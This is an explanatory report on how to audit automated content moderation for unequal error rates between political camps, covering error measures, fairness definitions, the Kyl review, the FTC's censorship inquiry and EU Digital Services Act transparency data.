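# Auditing automated content moderation for unequal error rates between political camps

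## Automated moderation, its two kinds of error, and the dispute over political bias

Content moderation is how a platform such as Facebook, YouTube, TikTok or X decides which posts to carry and how widely to show them. Each company writes rules against content such as threats, hate speech, spam and medical misinformation, and acts on posts that break them. Much of what the rules forbid, including slurs and false claims about vaccines, is legal in the United States. Platforms may still remove it because the First Amendment restricts the government and leaves private companies free to choose what they host. Users post far more than human moderators could review, so software does most of the sorting.

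For about a decade, politicians and activists in the United States have accused automated moderation software, and the companies behind it, of political bias. Conservatives mostly say that it removes too many of their posts, while critics on the left mostly say that it allows too much abuse and falsehood from the right. An auditor can test these accusations by counting the mistakes on each side, but this is difficult when the two sides disagree about which decisions were mistakes.

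### From post to decision

When a user publishes a post, the platform runs it through one or more classifiers. A classifier is a program trained on examples labelled by people. It outputs a score, roughly an estimate of how likely the post is to break a particular rule. The platform's staff choose a threshold, the score above which the system acts, and often set several with different consequences. For example, a platform might remove a post when its hate-speech score passes 0.95, and send it to a human reviewer, attach a warning label or demote it (show it to fewer people) when the score is between 0.7 and 0.95. Below the lowest threshold, nothing happens unless another user reports the post.

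The author may then appeal, and a reviewer or a second model checks the post again and may restore it. Appeals can correct wrongful removals but not missed violations, because someone whose threat was left up has no reason to complain. Demotion is harder to contest than removal because the author may never learn of it.

In August 2025 TikTok said that automation both identified and carried out more than 85% of its removals. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, moved partly away from automation that year. *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes*, published in January 2025 by its policy chief Joel Kaplan, announced that automated scanning would concentrate on illegal and severe material such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud, and that Meta would wait for a user's report before acting on lesser violations. Kaplan wrote that Meta had made millions of removals a day in December 2024,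 and estimated that one or two of every ten may have been mistakes. He also described using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to give a second opinion on some posts before Meta acted. According to its integrity report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta was also using these models to clear posts from human review queues, and judged them better than human reviewers in some policy areas. These are the companies' own figures, and neither company broke them down by users' politics.

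### Counting the mistakes

A *camp* is a political group whose treatment an auditor compares with another's, such as Republicans and Democrats in the United States. A *violation* is a post that breaks the rule the platform is enforcing, as judged by a stated standard, and a *compliant post* is one that does not. The system can make two kinds of error. A *false positive*, or false removal, is a compliant post that the system acts against, and a *false negative*, or missed violation, is a violation that it leaves alone.

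Either kind of error can be counted only after someone has decided which posts are violations. The judgment that an audit treats as correct for a post is the post's *reference label*. It might come from a lawyer, a panel of volunteers or the platform's own reviewers, and they will not always agree.

Suppose members of a hypothetical group, camp A, publish 1,000,000 posts, of which 10,000 are violations, and that the reference labels are, for now, beyond dispute.

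| Camp A's posts | Removed | Left up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Compliant posts | 4,950 | 985,050 | 990,000 |
| All posts | 12,950 | 987,050 | 1,000,000 |

Five measures follow from these counts:

| Measure | Definition | Camp A |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of the camp's posts that are violations | 10,000 / 1,000,000 = 1% |
| False negative rate | share of all violations that the system misses | 2,000 / 10,000 = 20% |
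| False positive rate | share of all compliant posts that the system acts against | 4,950 / 990,000 = 0.5% |
| Removal rate | share of all posts that the system removes, rightly or wrongly | 12,950 / 1,000,000 = 1.3% |
| Precision | share of removed posts that really were violations | 8,000 / 12,950 = 62% |

Using the same table, the platform could truthfully say that it leaves up 99.5% of camp A's compliant posts, and a member of camp A could truthfully reply that 38% of the removals were wrong. Compliant posts outnumber violations by 99 to 1, so even a very small false positive rate produces thousands of false removals, enough to make up a large share of all removals. In disputes about moderation, one side often cites the false positive rate while the other cites precision.

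Moving the threshold reduces one error rate but raises the other, and only a better classifier reduces both. Suppose the platform raises the threshold until the system removes only 6,000 of camp A's violations and 990 of its compliant posts. The false positive rate falls to 0.1% and precision rises to about 86%, but the false negative rate doubles to 40%. In January 2025, Meta promised to make a similar change by requiring much higher confidence before taking a post down. The change will appeal to people who worry mainly about silenced speech but not to those who worry mainly about harassment.

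It is harder to tell whether the system treats camp A worse than another camp, because the two camps may break the rules at different rates. Auditors can avoid part of this difficulty by using *matched pairs*, which are pairs of posts that differ only in the political feature under test, such as the same insult aimed once at Republicans and once at Democrats. If the classifier scores the two posts differently, only the political feature can explain the gap.

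### The political dispute

Conservatives have the longer list of famous cases. The one in ITIF's *The Facts Behind Allegations of Political Bias on Social Media*, a review by a Washington technology-policy think tank ahead of the 2024 election, includes Mike Lindell, the chief executive of the pillow company MyPillow, and the former White House strategist Steve Bannon. ITIF adds that every elected American official whom a platform had suspended or banned up to then was a Republican. In October 2020 Twitter blocked links to a *New York Post* article about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter, a decision that Jack Dorsey, then its chief executive, later admitted was wrong. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube all banned Donald Trump in January 2021 and let him back between November 2022 and March 2023. He sued, and the companies eventually paid: $24.5 million from YouTube, $25 million from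 Meta and $10 million from X, according to FIRE's *Why YouTube caving to Trump is cowardly*. (FIRE is a free-speech organisation, and as the title suggests, it thinks the companies should have fought.)

Conservatives also point out that most political donations from the companies' employees go to liberal candidates, although the companies' own political action committees give more evenly. Donations are at best evidence of a motive, and a company may have settled only because it preferred paying to fighting a sitting president in court. The Twitter case is stronger evidence because the company's chief executive conceded the error, but it involved only one decision about one story.

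Complaints from the left are mostly about false negatives. Civil rights groups say that platforms do too little about hate speech and other conduct that endangers minorities, and critics say the same about misinformation. Some also argue that the platforms favour the right. Media Matters, a progressive research group, found that right-leaning Facebook pages published 26% of the posts on political pages in the first nine months of 2020 but earned 43% of the interactions. ITIF notes that part of that gap may come from left-leaning pages posting less. The figures also measure which posts attract attention, not which ones a classifier removes. Some complaints from the left do concern false positives, as when left-leaning YouTube channels, like right-leaning ones, object to the company removing advertising from their political videos.

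New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights has most firmly rejected the conservative charge, in a 2021 study that attributed claims of anti-conservative bias to "distortions and falsehoods". Critics replied that its funder, Craig Newmark, had also given money to Biden's campaign and the Democratic National Committee. Paul Barrett, the center's deputy director, restated the position in *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship* (Jackson, 2025), which collected replies from fourteen scholars. Barrett says that no systematic studies support the accusation. He grants that platforms sanction conservatives more often, but a 2024 paper in *Nature* offers an innocent explanation, which is that conservatives share more low-quality information. The researchers found this even when they let Republicans decide what counted as low quality, which partly answers the worry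 about liberal fact-checkers.

That is a good reply to anyone who infers bias from removal rates alone, but it does not measure error rates. A camp that breaks the rules more often should have more posts removed, but the system could still make more mistakes on its compliant posts, and a study of who shares what cannot rule that out. Other respondents were more cautious than Barrett. Filippo Menczer of Indiana University, whose own 2019 experiment on Twitter found no evidence of platform bias, told Jackson that studies that old cannot exclude political censorship today, and mentioned reports that X under Elon Musk had suspended several liberal journalists. David Broniatowski of George Washington University reported that Facebook had removed vaccine-sceptical accounts at 2.13 times the rate of pro-vaccine ones. He attributed this to flawed enforcement, which had also affected some pro-vaccine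 content, and saw no sign of deliberate targeting. ITIF concluded that the research could neither prove nor disprove bias, partly because outsiders see so little of how platforms moderate.

### The Kyl review

In 2016, after the Republican senator John Thune raised concerns, Facebook examined its own Trending Topics feature and reported no systematic bias. That finding was unlikely to persuade people who already distrusted the company. In 2018, after members of Congress had questioned Mark Zuckerberg about bias, Facebook brought in an outsider, the former Republican senator Jon Kyl, to investigate. It released his findings to date on August 20, 2019.

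Kyl asked conservatives what bothered them. Their complaints can help a company learn which rules people resent and which decisions baffle them, but they cannot yield an error rate, and Kyl measured none. Even if an interviewer reached every member of camp A with a removed post, many of the 8,000 people whose posts broke the rules would feel as wronged as the 4,950 whose posts complied, and without reference labels the interviewer could not tell them apart. The interviewer would also learn nothing about the 985,050 compliant posts that the system left alone, or about any other camp.

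Next TV's *Facebook Hammered Over 'Bias' Audit* reports criticism of the review from both sides. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri and a severe critic of the technology companies, called it "a smokescreen disguised as a solution". He wanted Facebook to give a trusted third party access to its algorithm, key documents and moderation protocols, and then to publish the results. Vanita Gupta, who led the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, called the review "a make-believe solution in search of a phantom problem" and a distraction from white supremacist propaganda on the site. Facebook promised to keep examining its practices and conceded that it would make bad calls, "some of which may appear to strike harder at conservatives".

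Hawley was right that listening to complaints is not an audit, but the access he asked for would not have been enough to find error rates. Code and rulebooks show how a system is supposed to work. Hawley's third party would also have needed a sample of posts from each camp, including posts that Facebook had left up, and reference labels that both camps could accept.

### The FTC's inquiry into "tech censorship"

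The federal government took up the conservative complaint in February 2025, a month after Trump returned to office. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, opened a public inquiry into whether platforms deny or degrade service to users because of what they say or whom they associate with. The FTC (2025) invited comments until May 21 from people whom platforms had "banned, shadow banned, demonetized, or otherwise censored". (Shadow banning means hiding a user's posts without telling them.) It named two possible legal violations, unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers and unfair competition.

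The FTC received more than 3,000 comments. Like Kyl's interviews, they are weak evidence about error rates, because the FTC asked for the experiences of people who believed a platform had censored them, and those people chose whether to write in. The comments may still be adequate as leads for a law-enforcement agency.

The most direct result so far is an investigation of YouTube. Insurance Journal's *FTC Probing YouTube Over Social Media Policies* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the case, reported that by late August 2026 the FTC was in the final stages of preparing a possible lawsuit. The FTC is examining whether YouTube broke its own published policies when it banned or demoted content, and so misled people who had signed up believing they could post it. The FTC had not accused the company of wrongdoing, the investigation could still end without a case, and some career staff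 privately opposed filing one. Such a lawsuit would have little precedent. Courts have given platforms broad leeway to remove what users post, often comparing them to newspapers making editorial choices.

The theory applies whether or not a platform treats the camps differently. "Whatever your policies are, you have to follow them," the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that month. He was objecting to false positives under the platform's own rules, and a company that wrongly removed posts from left and right equally often would fail the test just as badly. His earlier complaints went further. As a commissioner in the last months of the Biden administration, he charged that the biggest platforms had "banned dissent" on COVID-19 vaccines, mask mandates, transgender issues and the 2020 election. If a platform had a rule against such posts and applied it correctly, the removals were not false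 positives by its own standard. The complaint is then about the rule itself, and counting the classifier's mistakes cannot settle it.

The FTC has also pursued alleged political bias outside content moderation. In April 2026 it accused the advertising agencies WPP, Publicis and Dentsu of colluding on "brand safety" standards, which govern what material their clients' advertisements may appear beside, and so cutting off revenue from disfavoured political viewpoints. All three settled, and another agency, Havas, later agreed to a similar order. Ferguson also wrote to Apple about reports that Apple News suppresses right-wing sources, and to Google about Gmail's handling of Republican campaign email.

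Some defenders of free speech regard all this as the greater danger. In its comment on the inquiry, FIRE argued that the FTC was misapplying consumer protection law and that its real target was the platforms' moderation decisions. Ferguson had said he was looking for "exercises of market power" and not for "censorship qua censorship". *The New Jawboning* (2026), from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that the administration condemned its predecessor for pressuring platforms and then used the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission to do much the same. Jawboning is informal government pressure on private companies.

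## Stating the accusation as a claim that can be tested

"The platform is biased against us" can mean that a company removes more of one camp's posts, that it makes more mistakes on them, that its rules are unfair, or that its staff are hostile. Each charge needs different evidence, and any one could be true without the others. In June 2019 Senator Hawley introduced a bill to encourage moderation "that is politically neutral", a phrase that could apply to any of the four charges. Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020), in *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, quote the bill and then express neutrality as equations that data could contradict. To use such an equation, an auditor must first settle the standard, the action, the stage, the unit and the meaning of "camp".

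### The five choices

The standard for judging errors might be the law, the platform's written rule or what users want. Removing a lawful slur can be correct under the platform's rule and a false positive under the law. Whether the removal matches what users want depends on which users the auditor asks.

Two American state laws set different tests for moderation. The *2023 Florida Statutes* require platforms to publish their moderation standards and apply them "in a consistent manner", so a company is judged against its own rules. In Texas, Section 143A.002 of the Civil Practice and Remedies Code (2021) bars a platform from censoring users because of their viewpoint, so a company with a rule against some opinion would break the law even by enforcing that rule perfectly. Trade associations sued over both laws, and the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts. Masnick (2026) reported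 on the website Techdirt that in June 2026 a federal judge in Florida refused to decide that state's case without a trial.

**The action.** Section 143A.001 of Texas law defines "censor" as to block, ban, remove, deplatform, demonetize, de-boost or restrict expression, among other things. That breadth may suit a statute, but an auditor who counts a warning label and an account ban as two acts of censorship loses most of the information. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), which sets the templates for transparency reports, requires platforms to give separate counts of posts they removed, demoted, labelled or age-restricted, and of accounts they suspended or terminated.

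An auditor can examine the classifier's raw score, the automatic action that follows, or the outcome after appeal, and the results may differ by stage. If the lowest threshold for action is 0.7, a classifier that gives one camp's posts 0.4 and similar posts from the other camp 0.3 is skewed, but no user will notice. Appeals can also create a gap. Suppose the false positive rate is 0.5% in both camps, and authors in one camp appeal 60% of wrongful removals while authors in the other appeal only 20%. If every appeal succeeds, the rates after appeal are 0.2% and 0.4%.

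Platforms use the European templates to report how many decisions they upheld and reversed after complaints. The templates also cover complaints by people who reported a post that the platform then left up, so in the EU an appeal can correct a missed violation as well as a false removal.

Auditors can count posts, accounts or views. Meta counts posts when it measures wrongful removals, but for missed violations it estimates the share of views that went to violating content because, as Meta's *Prevalence* explains, one violating post may reach a million people and another may reach none. Counting views makes sense for measuring harm, but it means that nobody can combine the two figures into a pair of error rates.

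The result of an audit can depend on how it defines a political camp. If a platform removes a Democrat's insult about a Republican senator from a discussion of gun control, the removal counts as action against Democrats when "camp" means the speaker's politics, and as protection for Republicans when it means the target's politics. If it means the topic, the post may belong to neither camp. Jiang and colleagues grouped comments by the leaning of the YouTube channel that posted the video, so a liberal's comment swearing at a conservative broadcaster under the broadcaster's video went into the right-leaning group. Their study can show whether YouTube moderates comments differently on left-leaning and right-leaning channels, but not whether it treats conservative commenters worse than liberal ones.

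### Three definitions of equal treatment

Even after these choices, "equal" has at least three meanings, whose standard names are independence, separation and sufficiency. The table compares camp A from the earlier example with three hypothetical versions of camp B. Each camp publishes 1,000,000 posts.

| | Camp A | Camp B, careless removals | Camp B, lenient removals | Camp B, more violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
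| Violations | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Violations removed | 8,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 24,000 |
| Compliant posts removed | 4,950 | 9,950 | 2,475 | 4,850 |
| Removal rate | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.65% | 2.9% |
| False positive rate | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 70% | 60% | 20% |
| Precision | 62% | 23% | 62% | 83% |

**Independence, or equal removal rates.** Jiang and colleagues write M for the decision on an item (moderated or left alive) and P for its political leaning. The P outside the brackets means "the probability of", and the upright bar means "given that":

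P(M | P=left) = P(M | P=right)

Independence requires the system to remove the same share of each camp's posts. An auditor using this definition would pass a system that handles camp B carelessly, even if it removes twice as many of that camp's compliant posts and misses most of its violations. The *Classification* chapter of *Fairness and Machine Learning*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the parallel case of a company that hires from two groups at the same rate but picks carefully in only one of them. The same auditor would fail a platform that enforced its rule without mistakes if one camp broke the rule more often. People who cite totals of bans and removals are appealing to independence, usually without saying so. In the United States they are mostly conservatives, since platforms sanction their side more.

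**Separation, or equal error rates.** Here the comparison is between posts that are alike in the respects that ought to matter:

P(M | P=left, J) = P(M | P=right, J)

J stands for the variables that can justify a removal. If J is simply the reference label, the equation becomes two requirements:

P(M=moderated | P=left, compliant) = P(M=moderated | P=right, compliant)

P(M=moderated | P=left, violation) = P(M=moderated | P=right, violation)

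The upper line requires equal false positive rates. The lower line requires the system to catch the same share of each camp's violations, which makes the false negative rates equal too. By this definition, the system treats camp A and the version of camp B with more violations equally, although it removes more than twice as many of camp B's posts.

Jiang and colleagues had no reference labels, so they built J from stand-ins such as swear words in the comment, the video's views, likes, dislikes and extremeness, and whether fact-checkers had found misinformation in the video. Because matching comments on so many variables at once is difficult, they reduced J to a propensity score, the probability that a comment with those features sits under a left-leaning video (or, equivalently, a right-leaning one), and compared comments with similar scores. YouTube failed the independence test but passed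 this one, so the result depended on the choice of definition.

Barocas and colleagues treat this kind of comparison as related to separation, and warn against conditioning on the mechanism through which a decision-maker discriminates. Dislikes may be part of such a mechanism. If left-wing users dislike and report right-leaning videos in bulk, and the platform responds by removing more comments there, an audit that adjusts for dislikes will count the extra removals as justified. An auditor who thinks mass reporting is part of the unfairness should leave dislikes out of J.

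Requiring equal error rates, known as separation, faces a serious objection even when the labels are good. Where base rates differ, the most accurate classifier will generally make errors at different rates in each group, and forcing the rates together means doing worse for someone. Barocas and colleagues reply that separation draws attention to whom the mistakes harm. That seems the right emphasis for moderation, since a user whose compliant post was removed gains nothing from the classifier's overall accuracy. Academic auditors tend to favour separation, and so, in effect, does anyone who complains of false removals or missed violations.

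**Sufficiency, or equal precision.** The condition now is that the system acted, and the question is whether it was right to:

P(violation | M=moderated, P=left) = P(violation | M=moderated, P=right)

Platforms prefer this kind of measure, although they do not split it by camp. According to Meta's *Precision*, the company samples posts it has acted on and has reviewers label them against its own policies, sometimes using two reviewers per post and a third to break ties. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of the year. As with camp A, the choice of denominator changes how large the error rate looks. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything posted, while roughly one removal in ten that quarter was a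 mistake.

An auditor who looked only at precision would pass the lenient version of camp B, where the system removes compliant posts half as often as in camp A and lets 60% of violations through. Precision does not measure missed violations, which are the left's complaint. The full textbook definition of sufficiency would reveal the gap because it also compares the posts left up, of which violations make up 0.2% in camp A and 0.6% in lenient camp B. An auditor who required equal precision would also fail some systems that make errors at equal rates, as the last column of the table shows, because an imperfect classifier generally cannot satisfy both separation and sufficiency when base rates differ.

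A single precision figure can also mislead because it mostly reflects the largest categories. Meta's *False Positive Volume* makes this point, noting that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam a quarter but fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement. An overall precision of 91% may therefore be a poor guide to precision on political speech, so an audit should examine each rule separately. The European templates are closer to what an auditor needs because they require accuracy, precision and recall (the share of violations caught) for each classifier. The largest platforms must also break these down by official EU language, but no platform has to break them down by political camp.

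### A biased rule, biased enforcement and intent

Suppose a platform forbids a particular claim about vaccines, that 3% of camp A's posts and 0.1% of camp B's make the claim, and that the classifier makes no mistakes. Out of a million posts from each camp, the platform removes 30,000 of camp A's and 1,000 of camp B's. Both camps have error rates of zero and precision of 100%, so separation and sufficiency hold exactly, even though camp A has thirty times as many posts removed. Any unfairness would lie in the rule. Barocas and colleagues describe an employer who demands more education than a job needs, knowing that one group has less of it. The employer can apply that requirement without error and still discriminate.

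To test the rule itself, the auditor needs a standard other than the rule. If that standard were American law, nearly all of the 31,000 removals would be false positives, and the thirty-to-one burden would reappear as a gap in error rates. But the law is a crude standard, because it would also make removing a lawful slur a mistake. An auditor could instead ask a panel drawn from both camps whether the claim should be forbidden, or check whether the platform also forbids comparable falsehoods that are popular in camp B. Neither method settles whether the rule is fair, since a rule may burden one camp heavily and still be justified by the harm it prevents. But if the auditor tests the rule and the classifier separately, the platform can at least tell whether to retrain its classifier or rewrite its policy.

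Intent is a third matter, and error rates are poor evidence of it. Engineers with no political motive may train a classifier on many more examples from one camp, and it may then make more mistakes on the other. Conversely, an executive could write a rule against an opinion out of dislike for the people who hold it, and the platform could enforce that rule without error. Internal messages, drafts of the rule and testimony are far more direct evidence of motive. A claim under the Texas law would need such evidence, since it depends on whether a platform acted because of viewpoint, while a claim of inconsistent enforcement under the Florida law could rest largely on error rates.

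### The 54-to-1 count

In October 2021 the Media Research Center, a conservative media watchdog, announced that social media companies had censored Republican members of Congress 54 times as often as Democratic ones. *STUDY: Big Tech Censors GOP Congressmen By 54-1 More than Democrats* (Schemmel and Gainor, 2021) drew the figure from the group's CensorTrack database and covered the last two congressional delegations. YouTube deleted a video from Senator Ron Johnson and one from Senator Rand Paul, and suspended both senators' accounts. Twitter marked a tweet by Representative Thomas Massie about natural immunity and vaccine mandates as misleading and stopped people from liking or sharing it.

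The ratio combines labels, removals and suspensions from three platforms with different rules. Schemmel and Gainor do not say whether the 54 are actions or members. If they are actions, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene presumably accounts for more than half, since the article attributes at least 30 to her, including at least 24 labelled tweets. The ratio also depends on whether cases are counted before or after appeal. The single Democratic case is a video of Representative Marie Newman putting up a transgender flag. Facebook removed the video as hate speech, then restored it with an apology. If cases were counted after appeal, the Democratic total would be zero and the ratio infinite. If only admitted mistakes are counted, the article's tally is one for each party, because Facebook also conceded that it had wrongly removed an advertisement by a Republican candidate, Rich McCormick.

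Still, the gap is large. The parties had similar numbers of seats, and Republicans are very unlikely to have posted 54 times as much. But the count doesn't show whether the posts broke the rules. Media Matters had made that point a year earlier, when the Media Research Center reported 65 restrictions on Trump's accounts and none on Biden's. *No, it's not proof of "bias" when social media companies enforce their rules* (Molloy, 2020) replied that rules are enforced mostly against people who break them. Like Barrett's defence of the platforms, this reply leaves open whether they had restricted only violations.

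The count would need several additions to become a test. To test independence, an auditor would need the number of posts that each party's members published on each platform, and a separate tally for each action. Reference labels for the restricted posts would let the auditor calculate precision and so test sufficiency. Testing separation would also require labelled samples, from both parties, of the posts that the platforms left alone. Finally, the auditor would have to search for cases in the same way for both parties. Schemmel and Gainor end by asking readers who have been censored to get in touch. To the extent that the database relies on such reports, it will contain more cases from the group's readers, who are mostly conservative.

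### A model specification

An auditor should also decide in advance how large a gap counts. Jiang and colleagues treat equality as the null hypothesis, which an accuser has to reject with statistical confidence. Putting the burden of proof on the accuser is sensible, but a test may fail to reject equality simply because the sample is small. Setting a margin helps, and it should apply to the error rate rather than the share of posts left up. Under the 80 percent rule in American discrimination law, one group's acceptance rate should be at least four fifths of the other's. If an auditor applied that rule to the share of posts left up, a platform that left up 99% of one camp's posts and 90% of the other's would pass with a ratio of 0.91, despite removing ten times the share of posts from the second camp.

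The specification below is for a hypothetical platform.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Claim | In the first half of 2026 the hate-speech classifier wrongly removed posts by Republicans and by Democrats at different rates. |
| Standard | The platform's written hate-speech rule, as it stood on 1 January 2026. |
| Action | Removal. The auditor tallies demotions, labels and suspensions separately. |
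| Stage | The automatic decision. The auditor repeats the calculation for outcomes after appeal. |
| Unit | The post, with at most 20 posts from any one account. |
| Camp | The author's party, which the auditor assigns before seeing any moderation decision. |
| Equality to test | P(M=moderated \| P=Republican, compliant) = P(M=moderated \| P=Democrat, compliant) |
| Reference label | The majority view of a panel with equal numbers from each party, who see neither the author's party nor the platform's decision. |
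| Decision rule | Take the ratio of the two false positive rates and its 95% confidence interval. Report "unequal" if the whole interval lies below 0.8 or above 1.25, "equal within the margin" if it lies wholly between them, and "undecided" otherwise. |
| Also report | Each party's false negative rate, removal rate and precision. |
| Outside the claim | Whether the rule is fair, and what anyone at the company intended. |

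## Obtaining the decisions and assigning accounts to political camps

An auditor who follows this specification needs the classifier's decision on each post, including posts it took no action on, and each author's party. The platform has the decisions but rarely shares them. Most users never state a party, so the auditor must often infer it from their behaviour.

### Where to find the decisions

Measuring either error rate requires the text of removed posts. Someone has to read those posts to identify the compliant ones, which are the false positives. The posts are also needed for the false negative rate because, if the system works at all, they include many of the violations. An auditor who sees only what remains online can collect missed violations but cannot calculate what share of all violations they make up.

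| Source | Can it count false positives? | Can it count false negatives? |
|---|---|---|
| Company logs that keep removed posts and scores | Yes | Yes |
| Two snapshots of public posts | Partly, for posts that survived until the first snapshot | Partly, with the same limit |
| Later checks of account status | No | No |
| Test accounts | A few, if the accounts post | A few, if the auditor posts violations |
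| Queries to a vendor's interface | For the vendor's classifier only | For the vendor's classifier only |
| Public databases and reports | No | No |

A company's log is the best source if it holds the text, the score, the threshold in force and the result of any appeal. With the scores, an auditor can calculate what the error rates would have been at another threshold. Companies already sample such logs to measure precision. But Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who work at Meta, point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that the people who measure it share a rulebook, training and tools with the system they are measuring, so a mistake in the rulebook can go unnoticed.

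They propose a check that needs no sample. If R is the number of removals that the platform itself reversed on appeal, and F is the number of all wrongful removals, then

R ≤ F

Suppose a platform promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong, then makes 1,000,000 removals and reverses 47,000 of them. If the reversals were correct, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong and the platform broke its promise. It could have kept the promise only if more than 36% of the reversals were mistakes. This holds even if the people who appeal are unrepresentative, because wronged users who don't appeal can only add to the number of wrongful removals. Similarly, the number of posts that the platform first left up and then removed after a user's report is a minimum for missed violations.

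The check cannot compare camps. If a platform reverses 4,000 removals in camp A and 2,000 in camp B, the auditor learns the minimum number of wrongful removals in each camp but not which camp had more, because camp B may include 10,000 people whose posts were wrongly removed and who never appealed. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot evaluate discrimination.

Outsiders can save a set of public posts, look for the same posts some weeks later, and treat the missing ones as removals. They can label the missing posts because they saved the text. But software often acts within moments of a post going up, and the first snapshot won't include anything already removed. Snapshots also miss demotion, since demoted posts stay up.

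A post may also be missing because its author deleted it. Suppose an auditor saves 10,000 posts from each camp, and within a month the platform removes 100 from each. Users in camp A delete another 400 of their own posts, and users in camp B delete 200. If the auditor counts every missing post as a removal, the reported removal rates are 5% and 3%, when the true rate is 1% in both camps. Some apparent deletions can also be the platform's decisions, because Twitter used to lock some accounts until their owners deleted the offending tweet.

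Taking snapshots has also become harder. X ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and a year later Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Researchers also cannot freely share the posts they saved. To comply with X's terms, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*) published their data without the posts themselves, leaving others to fetch the text from X. Anyone who does so later will get only the posts that are still online, so an audit of removals would be missing the removed posts.

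Checking the status of accounts avoids part of this problem because X shows different notices for suspended accounts and accounts that no longer exist. The 2024 *Nature* paper on low-quality news measured suspensions this way. However, a suspension notice does not identify the posts that led to it, so an auditor can compare suspension rates but cannot tell which suspensions were mistakes.

**Test accounts.** An auditor who creates the accounts decides their politics and knows what they did. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from the American election of November 2024. A language model controlled each account, following one of 14 personas built from census data and a Pew survey of political types. The accounts liked posts, followed people and read replies but never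 posted, so the experiment produced no moderation decisions to check. It did measure how X ranked other people's posts, and found that the algorithmic feed amplified right-leaning material.

If an auditor posted from test accounts, a thousand compliant posts would produce about five false removals at a false positive rate of 0.5%, too few to compare two camps. To measure missed violations, the auditor would have to publish threats or slurs where real people would see them. New accounts also look like spam, so a platform may treat them more harshly than established ones.

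Some companies sell or give away access to a classifier that returns a score for any text. An auditor can submit labelled posts and count both kinds of error, but a platform that uses the same classifier may choose a different threshold from the auditor's or combine the score with other signals.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to open some of these records. Its strictest duties apply to services with more than about 45 million monthly users in the EU. Reddit became one of these services in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

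The EU requires the largest platforms to publish error figures twice a year, by the end of February and the end of August, using common templates. The first reports to use these templates appeared in February 2026. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the reports of the eight largest social media platforms. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages, as the rules require, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

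Trujillo and colleagues describe no breakdowns by political leaning. Language is a poor substitute because a figure for German covers supporters of every party in Germany and Austria.

Even if platforms did split these figures by camp, the figures might not show whether error rates differ. The law does not define "accuracy", though platforms must disclose their method. Agarwal and colleagues observe that a platform could define accuracy as the share of decisions that users did not get overturned, so granting fewer appeals would improve the score. Under the textbook definition, the share of all posts handled correctly, a system can score well while missing many violations, because most posts are compliant. In the earlier example, the system handles 99.3% of camp A's posts correctly, but a system that never removed anything would score 99.0%. This is how Facebook could report 100% accuracy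 alongside 52% recall.

Users have contested 165 million decisions since the law took effect, and platforms have reversed nearly 50 million of them, about 30%, according to Commission figures that Agarwal and colleagues cite. Users who lose can go to an independent dispute body, and in the first half of 2025 these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. These users presumably have stronger cases than most, but the figure suggests that platforms also wrongly reject many complaints. These totals are not broken down by politics either.

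When a platform removes or restricts a post, it must give the user a statement of reasons and send a copy to a public database. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, anyone can search and download these records, which go back to September 2023. The eight platforms sent 630 million statements in the second half of 2025.

The collection of decisions is huge, but it contains no posts. Each record gives details such as the type of content, the ground for the decision and whether software made it. The platforms leave out the text and anything that identifies the user, so nobody can label the post or find out the author's politics. The collection also has no records of posts the system left alone, so auditors cannot use it to count missed violations.

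The details are not always reliable either. X marked nearly all its decisions as made without automation, although it often acted almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that researchers had seen the same mismatch in earlier reports. YouTube reported about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms of service, but the database held 170,000.

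**Independent audits.** The largest platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year and pay an outside firm to audit their compliance. They must publish the audit, their risk assessment and their response to the auditor's recommendations within three months of receiving the audit. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed this year's documents on December 1, when some platforms had yet to publish. Child safety was the main subject of the documents, and generative AI and scams were also common. Auditors sometimes contradict the company that pays them. For example, FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

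Political bias would fall within the scope of these assessments, because the law covers risks to freedom of expression, non-discrimination and elections. But an auditor can check whether a company has assessed a risk and taken reasonable steps without estimating any error rates, let alone separate rates for each party's supporters. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) quotes an earlier risk assessment in which Meta wrote that comparing over-removal across time or region was not feasible without shared metrics.

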